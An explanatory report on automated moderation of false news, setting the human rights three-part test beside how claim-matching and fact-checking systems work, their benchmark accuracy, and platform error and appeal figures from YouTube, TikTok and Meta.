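# Automated moderation of false news and the right to freedom of expression

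## False news, automated moderation and the human rights rules that apply

Automated moderation of false news uses software to find false claims in online posts and to decide, or help decide, what happens to those posts. Social media companies run the software, partly to enforce their own rules and partly because governments require or urge them to. Their decisions can affect the right to freedom of expression, which people have under international human rights law even when they are mistaken. Governments may restrict that right only if the restriction meets three conditions, which lawyers call the three-part test.

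### False news and illegal speech

False news means false or misleading factual claims presented as news or as fact, whatever the intent. Misinformation is false information spread without intent to deceive, while disinformation is spread in order to deceive or cause harm. The Venice Commission's *Freedom of Expression, Prohibition of Hate Speech and Promotion of Pluralism* (2026), a report by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, links disinformation to a goal of causing harm or achieving economic or political gain, and notes that people who share misinformation generally believe it. For example, a man who invents a story that a polling station has closed, hoping to keep his opponents' voters at home, spreads disinformation. If his neighbour believes the story and passes it on to warn her friends, she spreads misinformation, even if her post is identical to his.

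International and regional human rights law have no agreed definition of false news, according to the *Content moderation and freedom of expression handbook* (2023) by ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression. National laws mostly combine falsity with some kind of harm, and companies write their own definitions. When the handbook appeared, TikTok removed inaccurate content that caused significant harm "regardless of intent", and such harm could include damage to public trust in elections or scientific bodies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed misinformation that was likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. A false post about a scientific agency could therefore break TikTok's rule but not Meta's.

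Illegal speech is a separate category that only partly overlaps with false news. Incitement need not involve falsity, since a speaker can stir up violence with accurate facts. Defamation and fraud do involve falsity, but defamation must also damage someone's reputation, and fraud must be a dishonest attempt to profit. Most false news lacks these extra elements. For example, falsely posting that garlic cures influenza is legal in most countries.

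The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) urges states to consider not penalising untrue statements about public figures in defamation cases if they were published by mistake and without malice. The Council of Europe's *Freedom of expression*, a short official summary of European law, describes protection as "not restricted to 'true' statements". Some governments nevertheless punish false news as such. In December 2022 a Russian court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison over a YouTube video about the killing of Ukrainian civilians in Bucha. The court found that he had knowingly spread false information about the Russian armed forces. According to ARTICLE 19, he had shared images and stories from the BBC and other outlets.

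### What automated moderation does

Kaye (2018), then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, defined moderation in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* as the process by which internet companies determine whether users' posts meet the companies' rules. In automated moderation, software does part of this work by flagging a post and then either acting on it or referring it to a person. The company may remove the post, rank it lower in people's feeds, label it with a warning or correction, stop the author earning money from it, or disable the account. Lower ranking is the hardest of these to notice, because platforms rank every post anyway. ARTICLE 19 separates moderation from "curation", the ordinary ordering of feeds to suit each user, but concedes that down-ranking belongs to both. A false positive is a post that the system wrongly flags as false or rule-breaking. Over-removal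 is the removal of posts that break neither the law nor a rule that human rights law would accept. The Venice Commission warns that opaque or overly automated moderation can remove legitimate speech arbitrarily, but can also be too permissive.

### The treaties and their interpreters

The treaty with the widest reach is the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which more than 170 states have joined. The first paragraph of Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions "without interference" and allows no exceptions. The second protects freedom of expression, which includes the freedom "to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", across frontiers and through any medium. The third attaches "special duties and responsibilities" to freedom of expression and permits certain restrictions on it. Article 20 requires states to prohibit by law propaganda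 for war, and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. A ban under Article 20 must still meet the conditions of Article 19. Article 2 obliges states to give an effective remedy to anyone whose rights they violate.

The Covenant binds every branch and level of government in the states that have joined it. The Human Rights Committee, made up of eighteen experts elected by those states and serving in a personal capacity, interprets it. The Committee reviews reports from governments, hears complaints from individuals where a state has accepted that procedure, and publishes general comments on what the articles mean. General Comment 34 interprets Article 19 and expressly applies it to electronic and internet-based expression. A general comment does not bind states as a court judgment would. Its influence comes from the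 Committee's standing, and Coliver, in *Article 19*, an essay for the Open Society Justice Initiative, expected General Comment 34 to have a strong influence on courts, especially in the Middle East and Asia, which had no regional human rights tribunals.

*Article 10* (1950) of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and share information and ideas without "interference by public authority". It binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and larger. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets it, and states must comply with judgments against them. The Court reads the permitted exceptions strictly and extends protection to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

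Two further regional treaties protect freedom of expression. Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) binds the states of the Americas that have ratified it, which do not include the United States or Canada, and the Inter-American Commission and Court interpret it. Its wording is stricter than the Covenant's in one respect. It prohibits prior censorship, except to control children's access to public entertainments, and leaves states to impose liability after publication. Article 9 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) gives every individual the right to receive information and the right to express and disseminate opinions "within the law". Read alone, that phrase would let a government restrict any expression it chose to legislate against. The African Commission and the African Court interpret the Charter, and the Commission's 2019 declaration of principles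 on free expression requires restrictions to pass the same three-part test.

All four treaties bind states but do not bind companies directly. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should respect human rights, are not binding either. But states have duties that extend to private business, called positive obligations, which require them to take steps to protect a right as well as not violate it. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect people against private acts that would impair free expression, so far as the right can apply between private parties. The European Court of Human Rights has also held that real enjoyment of the freedom may require positive measures from the state.

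Article 19 and Article 10 protect the right to receive information as well as the right to impart it, so a platform that wrongly removes a post affects its readers as well as its author. General Comment 34 also recognises a public right to receive what the media produce. Readers have more trouble enforcing this right, and may have no case to bring even when they lose something that Article 10 protects. In *Akdeniz and Others v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a temporary ban on media reports about parts of a parliamentary inquiry. It accepted that a television journalist could bring a case, because the ban had stopped her publishing. It rejected the complaints of two academics with well-known social media accounts, because the ban had affected them only indirectly.

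### The three-part test

Article 19(3) allows a government to restrict expression only if the restriction is provided by law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. The government must show that the restriction meets all three conditions.

The UN Human Rights Committee treats a restriction on expression as "provided by law" only if the public can consult the rule, the rule is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it does not give officials unfettered discretion over what to suppress. ARTICLE 19 gives the example of an offence of spreading rumours in a way likely to affect the public's "general wellbeing". The offence fails this test because someone who repeats a story about a factory closure to a neighbour cannot know whether it is a rumour, whether telling one person counts as spreading it, or whose wellbeing is at stake. Kaye adds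 that rules a government adopts in secret also fail, and that independent judges should generally oversee restrictions.

The legitimate aims form a closed list:

- respect for the rights or reputations of others
- national security
- public order
- public health
- public morals

"Rights" here includes the other human rights, so a state may, for instance, restrict expression to protect voters from intimidation, but it may not use that aim to silence a call to boycott an election in which voting is optional. According to ARTICLE 19, a law to shield a religion from ridicule fails this part of the test because respect for a sacred text is not a listed aim, even if a comedian's joke about the text upsets believers. Protecting the truth is not a listed aim either, so a government that wants to restrict false news must connect the falsehood to one that is. Article 10 of the European Convention has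 a longer list that adds aims such as preventing crime, protecting confidential information and maintaining the authority of the courts.

To be necessary and proportionate, a measure must be capable of protecting the interest and be the least intrusive one that would do so, and its harm to expression must not outweigh its benefit. For example, the UN Human Rights Committee says that a government seeking to protect one community's language may not ban advertising, such as shop signs, in another language if it could protect the first without restricting speech. The Committee did accept a restriction on a Canadian teacher who had published material hostile to a religious community. The school authorities moved him to a post outside the classroom, which protected the children of that faith in the district.

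The two main interpreters of these rules, the European Court of Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee, differ on how closely to check a government's reasoning. The Court allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation", some room to judge for themselves whether a restriction is necessary, and then reviews their judgment. The Committee rejects that approach for Article 19 and makes its own assessment. When a government has officially proclaimed an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, Article 4 of the Covenant lets it depart from some of its obligations as far as the situation strictly requires. These include its obligations on free expression, but not the right to hold an opinion.

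A government can also influence what platforms remove without ordering them to remove particular posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets the duties of online platforms on illegal content, systemic risks, transparency and appeals. It requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks to public debate and elections, though it does not make false news illegal. The Venice Commission counts disinformation among the sources of those risks. Since 2025, an industry code on disinformation has served as a benchmark for whether platforms' efforts comply with the Act.

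However a restriction comes about, the bodies that apply the three-part test look at particular expression in a particular setting. The UN Human Rights Committee expects a government to demonstrate the threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and to establish a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. According to the Venice Commission, the European Court weighs the message's content, context and reach, the author's intent, and the severity of the sanction. Automated moderation relies on an estimate that a post is probably false or resembles something false, and it can take effect before any person has read the post. This raises the question of whether a system that estimates falsity across millions of posts can satisfy a test written for individual decisions.

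## How automated systems judge that a post is false

Software scores a post on features that often accompany false posts, such as a close resemblance to a known rumour, because it cannot inspect the event that the post describes. The company that runs the software decides how high the score must be before the company acts. Researchers usually divide the work into a series of steps, from finding claims worth checking to giving a verdict on them. CheckThat!, a yearly research competition, tests some of these steps separately, and *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes three tasks drawn from them. Platforms reveal less about their own tools. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022) surveyed moderation on fourteen platforms and found that most did not share details of how they detect misinformation. Most evidence about accuracy therefore comes from research systems.

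In a hypothetical case, a nurse posts: "URGENT. Our hospital has run out of oxygen and we are moving patients tonight." Her post is true, but three weeks earlier fact-checkers showed that a very similar rumour about a hospital in another city was false.

### Finding claims and matching them to earlier fact-checks

The system first picks out posts that contain a claim worth checking. A classifier, a program trained to sort examples into categories, scores each post on whether it states a checkable fact that could affect what people do. User reports can also add a post to the queue. The nurse's post scores high, while a colleague's complaint about a long shift scores low. The score measures how much a claim matters, not whether it is true, so a report of a real emergency can score as high as an invented one.

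The next step is claim matching, which links a new post to a claim that fact-checkers have already assessed. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two texts, the software treats their lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. This score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. If the nurse's post and the old rumour score 0.91, the system may apply the fact-checkers' verdict on the rumour to her post.

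Claim matching works well as a search tool. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems had to find the right fact-check for a social media post among as many as 272,447 candidates. A system succeeded if a relevant fact-check appeared in its top ten results. The system described in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) succeeded for 92% of posts when the post and the fact-check were in the same language, placing tenth, and for 80% when the languages could differ, placing fifth. This measure suits a human fact-checker, who can read all ten results and discard the bad matches, but not a platform that acts automatically on the top result without anyone checking it.

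Systems that compare only text also miss some matches. In the data behind the competition, about 15% of the links between posts and fact-checks depended on an attached image or video.

To use matching without a human reader, a developer must choose how similar two claims have to be before they count as the same. *FACTors* (2025), which presents a dataset of published fact-checks, used 1,000 hand-labelled pairs of claims to find such a cut-off. Reaching 95% precision required a similarity of 0.88, and at that precision about one in twenty of the matches in the sample was wrong. The nurse's post shows how such an error can arise. "Hospital A has run out of oxygen" and "Hospital B has run out of oxygen" share almost every word and most of their meaning, but one can be true while the other is false. A claim about the same hospital can also become true a week after fact-checkers rejected it.

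### Images, wording and accounts

Platforms use perceptual hashing to find copied pictures and video. This technique reduces an image to a short fingerprint of its main visual features. A resized or lightly edited copy has a similar fingerprint, so the software can find it without a person looking at either version. Singhal and colleagues describe a Meta tool, SimSearchNet++, that detects variations of an image this way.

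A match shows only that the picture has appeared before. Suppose the nurse has no time to take a photograph and copies the picture of empty cylinders from the earlier rumour. Her hospital has run out of oxygen, even though the picture was not taken there. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 25,000 fact-checked claims in 54 languages, scores four properties separately: whether the media are authentic, whether they appear in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether it omits crucial context. A fingerprint match mainly helps to judge the second property. The nurse's post would fail on that one but pass on the third.

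Many older detectors relied on wording and style. Developers collected posts that people had labelled true or false, counted features such as word frequencies and parts of speech, and trained a classifier to separate the two groups. Later versions used neural networks, which find useful patterns without a developer listing them. Both kinds measure how much a new post resembles the false posts in the training data. Capitals and an urgent tone may therefore count against a true post, while a calm, well-edited lie may pass. Singhal and colleagues note that moderation models can perform much worse on posts that differ from their training examples, as posts about a new disease or war will.

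Account and network signals describe who posted something and how it spread. A detector might use the age of the account, the pattern of shares, or whether the same people have spread debunked claims before. These signals can help expose a network of fake accounts pushing one story. But suppose the nurse opened a new account because her employer forbids staff to speak to the press, and local groups that had shared the old rumour now share her warning within minutes. Her score rises although she has done nothing deceptive.

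### Retrieving evidence and giving a verdict

The last step most resembles human fact-checking. The system turns the claim into search queries, collects documents, and selects a few passages that seem relevant. A language model then compares the claim with those passages and labels it, usually as "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence", or "conflicting evidence".

This step checks whether the claim agrees with whatever text the search found. For the nurse's post, the search might return the fact-check about the other city and a month-old press release in which her hospital called its oxygen supplies ample. The right verdict is "not enough evidence", because neither document is about tonight. A model that overlooks the dates could easily answer "refuted".

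### From a score to a decision

A platform may combine the results of these steps into one score or act on any of them alone. Either way, it must choose thresholds, the scores at which it acts on a post. For example, a platform might remove posts that score 0.95 or more, demote those above 0.80, label those above 0.70, and send those above 0.50 to a reviewer. If the nurse's post scores 0.84, the platform demotes it without a person looking at it. If the platform lowers the removal threshold to 0.80 during an epidemic, it removes the same post, although nobody has learned anything new about the hospital.

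Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes the system to miss more false posts. Suppose the platform carries 160 false posts about hospitals. At a threshold of 0.80, the system flags 100 posts, of which 80 are false. Its precision is 80%, and its recall, the share of all false posts that it flags, is 50%. At 0.95, it flags only 40 posts, of which 38 are false. Precision rises to 95% and false positives fall from 20 to two, but recall falls to about 24%. No threshold eliminates both errors unless every false post scores higher than every true one.

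People can also misread the score. A score of 0.84 means that 84% of similar posts are false only if the company has checked its scores against a large sample of such posts and adjusted them to match the share that were false. Scores that have been properly adjusted for vaccine rumours can still be inaccurate for posts about hospital shortages.

Research tools use thresholds in several ways. The fact-checking aid in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) compares the first 100 characters of a text with a database of debunked claims and displays only matches that score above 40. It links to the original debunk, so the user can see if the fact-check was about something else, such as a different hospital. Rothermel and colleagues score claims from −1 to +1 and treat everything between −1/3 and +1/3 as uncertain. A platform could use a similar middle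 band to avoid acting on weak evidence.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* that cautious rules made their fact-checking system less accurate. The system accepted a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the language model had rated at least one matching passage at 0.6 confidence or higher, and it applied three further consistency rules. The simplest version of the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence could settle. In 33 of these cases the model had all the evidence it needed, and in 18 the rules had overturned a definite verdict. The rules lowered accuracy on real-world claims by six percentage points. A moderator may still prefer to use them, because a wrong "not enough information" normally leaves a post online, while a wrong "refuted" may lead to its removal.

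### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

Fact-checking systems have improved a great deal on earlier detectors that relied on wording. They can now search for and cite evidence, handle images, and match claims across languages. Scores still vary widely because the criteria for success differ between tests.

The best-known test of the whole process is AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. A system earns credit for a verdict only if it also found adequate evidence for it. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best system in the first AVeriTeC competition scored 63%. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the second, which used 1,000 new claims, scored 33%. The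 two scores are not directly comparable, because the second competition changed how evidence was assessed. It also limited entrants to openly available models that could run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. The second winner's paper, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), reports that its system would have scored 41% under the old measure.

Systems score higher when only the verdict counts. On the 500 AVeriTeC claims set aside for development, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 53% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o alone and 72% for the same model inside InFact, a system that retrieves evidence for it. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) gave models written procedures drawn from the fact-checking guides of the news agency Agence France-Presse, and their best system reached 76.9%.

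For comparison, a program that answered "refuted" every time would score about 61%, because about 61% of the development claims are false. Chen and colleagues also report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here gives each of the four verdicts equal weight. It never rose much above 50 out of 100, which suggests that the systems handled the rarer verdicts poorly, including "not enough evidence", the verdict that the nurse needs.

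Finding the evidence is a large part of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that earlier systems were 54% to 73% accurate when software retrieved the evidence, and more than 81% accurate when people had collected it. Pavlíček and colleagues tested the same 293 claims against small collections of mostly relevant passages and then against full collections, including about twenty million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections. Models also make mistakes when they have the right passage. One model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but then entered "supported" as its verdict.

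Existing fact-checks make it far easier for automated systems to judge whether a claim is false. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on about 6,100 claims, using its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without web search or supplied fact-checks, standard models had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but did not help Google's Gemini models. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score reached 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the result mostly shows that a model can find the right fact-check and apply it. It provides little evidence that models can judge claims that nobody has checked, or that merely resemble a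 checked claim.

Claims that combine text and images remain harder to verify. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested systems from six teams on 352 such claims, again giving credit only for verdicts backed by adequate evidence. The winning system scored 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.11 for the organisers' baseline. The winning system scored zero on claims where the right answer was "not enough evidence", although the test contained few of them.

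These weaknesses matter for free expression because many systems are biased towards the verdict "refuted". At the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, human evaluators read 198 samples of evidence that systems had retrieved. The systems had labelled the claim "refuted" in 41% of the cases where the evaluators thought the evidence did not settle it, and in 12% of the cases where they thought the evidence supported it. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this bias raises a system's score, because 72% of the claims in the test are false.

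Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look wrong. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of published fact-checks concern true claims, so they used language models to write corrected versions of false claims to balance their data. Ordinary posts on a platform are unlikely to have the same mix of true and false claims, and accuracy on a benchmark therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a deployed system removes true posts.

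Many of these tests used small models or older ones, such as GPT-4o from 2024. The strongest current models would probably score higher, though larger models are not always more accurate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same evidence on 300 AVeriTeC claims. The smallest model judged 186 claims correctly, while a model three times its size from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger models declined to decide far more often, and were no more accurate when they did decide.

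### Hard cases

Some difficult posts contain everything a good reader needs to interpret them, and better models should be able to handle these. Others depend on facts that nobody has published yet.

Satire usually belongs to the first group. If a humour site announces that the health minister will replace oxygen with positive thinking, the sentence is false, but the site does not present it as fact. A capable model can recognise the joke from its absurdity and the site's name. The joke is harder to recognise when someone shares a screenshot without the name. Fact-checkers had to identify a satirical source for 5.6% of the claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test, presumably because some readers had taken the jokes seriously. It may be impossible to tell from the post whether the person who shared the screenshot was joking or had been fooled.

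Posts that quote a rumour in order to rebut it are easier to handle. A hospital spokesman who writes "It is false that we have run out of oxygen" repeats nearly all the words of the rumour, so a search based on word overlap will return his post along with the rumour. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) searched Twitter posts from 2020 and 2021 for 15,374 false claims about COVID-19 and retrieved the 100 most relevant posts for each claim. It then needed a second model to separate posts that supported the claims from posts that opposed them, which left 264,737 posts that took a side. The text of a post normally shows which side it takes, though sarcasm and bare screenshots will still cause some errors. A system that skips this second stage will penalise people who correct rumours.

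Models can also separate opinion from fact, but this only partly solves the problem. In the post "This minister is murdering our hospital: no oxygen since Tuesday", a model can treat "murdering" as an insult and check only the claim about oxygen. If the model judges that claim false and the platform removes the post, the platform also removes the criticism of the minister. Opinion also affects which facts people cite, as when a politician cites one good year of hospital spending and ignores four bad ones. AVeriTeC has a verdict for cherry-picking, and no system in 2025 scored above 0.1 on it. Stronger models may detect the missing years more often, but people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether leaving some out is misleading.

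Evidence about breaking news may not exist in any form that a search can reach. Models have become good at answering questions about recent events that news outlets have covered. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports 88% average accuracy on questions about emerging news over fourteen days, and about 95% for the best models. The best systems scored roughly 60% on a similar test in 2022. The nurse's post, however, comes before any news coverage, and checking it would require looking in the hospital's storeroom.

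Tests on recent claims have produced mixed results. Rothermel and colleagues found that performance dropped on claims published after a model's training data ended, which suggests that models partly rely on remembered verdicts. Most teams in the image-and-text competition did better on newer claims, but there were only 22 of these, and Cao and colleagues think that evidence about recent events was easier to find. Competitions also leave out many of the most doubtful claims. Akhtar and colleagues discarded any claim if their annotators still disagreed about the verdict after a second round of work.

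The fixed-evidence experiments by Pavlíček and colleagues are closer to the nurse's case. When the researchers withheld the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, the systems still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since a model's training data can cover old claims, but it can't cover what happened at a hospital tonight. A better model would more reliably return "not enough evidence". It still could not establish whether the nurse was telling the truth, so the company would have to decide what happens to posts that nobody can yet verify.

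An automated system can misjudge a scientific claim even when there is plenty of evidence about it, because the evidence changes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A system that checked posts against official advice in March 2020 would have marked a correct warning about airborne spread as false. Any benchmark that took its answers from the same advice would have counted that verdict as correct.

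Current models agree with fact-checkers on most false scientific claims, but often for different reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared the reasoning of three models with that of human fact-checkers and found that between 10% and 19% of each model's lines of reasoning matched the fact-checkers'. A panel of language models accepted most of the unmatched lines as relevant and sufficient. Different reasoning can be sound, so the low overlap is weak evidence of error. However, a moderator can infer little from agreement on the verdict about how a model would respond to a new finding that undermined the fact-checkers' reasons.

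A stronger model could help by flagging that the studies are few or that experts disagree, instead of treating official advice as settled. It still could not cite a study that had not been done. When the advice changes, a platform can rerun its checks and restore the posts it removed, but by then readers may have gone months without them.

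## How often automated moderation removes lawful speech

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often automated moderation wrongly removes posts as false news. Companies publish counts of removals and successful appeals, and Meta also estimates what share of its removals are mistakes, but most of these figures combine false news with nudity, spam and other violations. The closest evidence is in TikTok's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, when TikTok removed 218,163 videos in the European Union for misinformation and reversed 45,307 such removals on appeal.

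### What counts as over-removal

Human rights law may accept some company rules against false news, such as a narrow rule against posting the wrong date for an election, so removing a lawful post is not always over-removal.

Over-removal can happen in three ways. First, the post may be true. TikTok bans incorrect claims that a basic necessity has run out in a particular place, and a moderator who remembered the old rumour about oxygen might remove the nurse's warning under that rule. Second, the post may be false but break no rule. TikTok leaves up inaccurate claims that pose no risk of harm, so it would be a mistake to remove a video that gives the wrong year for a hospital's opening. Third, the post may break a rule that would violate human rights law, such as a ban on contradicting the health ministry.

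A company that checks its removals against its own rules can discover that a post it removed was true or harmless. But if its rules ban posts that contradict a ministry, it will count the removal of such a post as correct. Companies' published error figures therefore exclude any over-removal caused by the rules themselves.

### Why rare falsehoods lead to many false positives

Suppose that users publish 10 million posts, of which 1%, or 100,000, are false. A system with 90% recall flags 90,000 of the false posts. If it also flags 5% of the other 9.9 million posts, it produces 495,000 false positives. Its precision is only about 15%, because 90,000 of the 585,000 flagged posts are false. A stricter threshold might reduce recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative.

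| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Other posts flagged | 495,000 | 49,500 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 55% |
| False posts left up | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of all posts judged correctly | 95% | 99.1% |

The stricter threshold flags 445,500 fewer legitimate posts but leaves 30,000 more false ones online. Nearly half of the posts it flags are still not false.

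The proportion of false posts matters as much as the quality of the software. In the 2025 AVeriTeC test, 72% of the claims were false. At that proportion, the system with the looser threshold would have a precision of about 98% instead of 15%, even though its recall and false-positive rate would be the same.

Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of posts that a system judges correctly, hides this problem. In the example, a system that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. The DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, but does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) warn in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that each platform could therefore choose the measure that makes it look best.

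A flagged post is not necessarily removed. If people check every flagged post and judge it well, most false positives stay online. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), in a normal quarter its reviewers cleared millions of videos that its software had flagged.

### The switch to automation in 2020

When the pandemic kept many of those reviewers at home, YouTube chose to let software remove videos without a human check rather than remove fewer videos, knowing that this would take down some that broke no rule. Removals in April to June 2020 more than doubled from the previous quarter. They more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where the company accepted lower accuracy. YouTube mostly withheld strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, when software had acted alone.

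TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. This suggests that mistakes became more common without human review, and YouTube acknowledged that its software was less accurate than people in some cases.

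YouTube's figures give only a wide range for the share of removals that were wrong. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the more than 10.8 million removals, and YouTube reinstated about half of the appealed videos, or fewer than 1.5% of all those removed. If every user with a good case appealed, the error rate was below 1.5%. If the appealed videos were typical of the rest, it was about 50%.

They also provide little information about false news. MyJoyOnline (2020), a Ghanaian news site, reported that 33.5% of the removals were for child safety and 28.3% for "spam or misleading" content. YouTube did not report misinformation separately until the second quarter of 2022, when Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* listed just over 122,000 misinformation removals out of more than 4.4 million, or about 3%.

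Other companies also relied more on software during the pandemic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that the change became permanent, and criticises Meta in particular for reducing transparency and users' access to remedies at the time (EFF, 2026). Recent figures from TikTok are consistent with that claim. The company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade publication Social Media Today, citing TikTok's DSA report.

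### Reversals on appeal

TikTok's report on disinformation is unusual because it gives separate figures for three policies that cover false or misleading content. These are its EU totals for July to December 2025:

| Policy | Videos removed | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 218,163 | 62,111 | 45,307 | 72.9% | 20.8% |
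| Civic and election integrity | 26,615 | 5,888 | 4,637 | 78.8% | 17.4% |
| Edited media and AI-generated content | 170,680 | 37,409 | 32,783 | 87.6% | 19.2% |

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to how often a company makes mistakes. On TikTok, 84% of appeals against misinformation removals succeeded in France, compared with 73% in Germany. But the number of appeals equalled 34% of removals in Germany and only 20% in France, so TikTok reversed about 25% of its German removals and 17% of its French ones. Nobody knows how many of the uncontested removals in either country were wrong.

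The share of removals that TikTok reversed is closer to a minimum error rate, judged by TikTok's own rules, but it is still approximate. Users have 180 days to appeal, so some appeals in one half-year concern removals from the previous one, and TikTok can reverse a removal that was right. Still, a fifth is high compared with the share of videos TikTok reinstated across all its rules. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives a worldwide total of 204.5 million removals and 8.95 million reinstatements, or 4.4%. For the following quarter, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175.3 million and 8.36 million, or 4.8%. The difference may arise because misinformation is harder to judge than nudity, though EU users may also appeal more often than users elsewhere.

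Software may not have made most of the mistakes about misinformation. TikTok says that it removes videos automatically only when a violation is clear-cut, and that its moderators, who can consult fact-checkers, play a critical role in confirming misinformation. The report does not separate reversed removals made by software from those made by people. The figures therefore cover mistakes by both, and a moderator's mistake may have resulted from an incorrect flag.

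TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined the error rate of its automated moderation as the proportion of videos and ads that the company reinstated after an appeal, and put it at about 6% for September 2023. Social Media Today reported that TikTok claimed 99.1% accuracy for the second half of 2024. Error rates based on appeals leave out mistakes that nobody contests, as do those based on cases that users take to independent dispute bodies.

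### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Meta uses random samples of removals, which avoid this problem because they include posts whose removal nobody appealed. In January 2025, the company said that it would end its American fact-checking programme and rely less on automated scanning. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes".

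Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025.

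The company published its first worldwide precision figures later that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the averages were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a software bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

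Meta also stresses that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts in the third quarter of 2025. That percentage sounds small because it is a share of all posts, including those Meta left alone. Users published hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

To estimate precision, Meta's staff label a sample of removed posts as violating or not violating the company's policies. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may review a post, with a third to settle disagreements. These labelled samples are better evidence than appeals, but the headline figures cover whole platforms, not misinformation alone, and an overall average can hide serious problems in a small category. Suppose that Facebook removes 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 5 million posts about health with 50% precision. Overall precision would be 91%, although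 half the removals of health posts were wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges this problem, and the company measures precision separately for different harms before adding up its mistakes.

Changes to a platform's rules can also change its figures. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, argues that Meta's figures for early 2025 probably do not reflect activity on its platforms, because the company's policy changes in January affected how it assessed violations such as hate speech. If a company stops banning an insult, posts that contain it no longer count as violations, even though users still see them.

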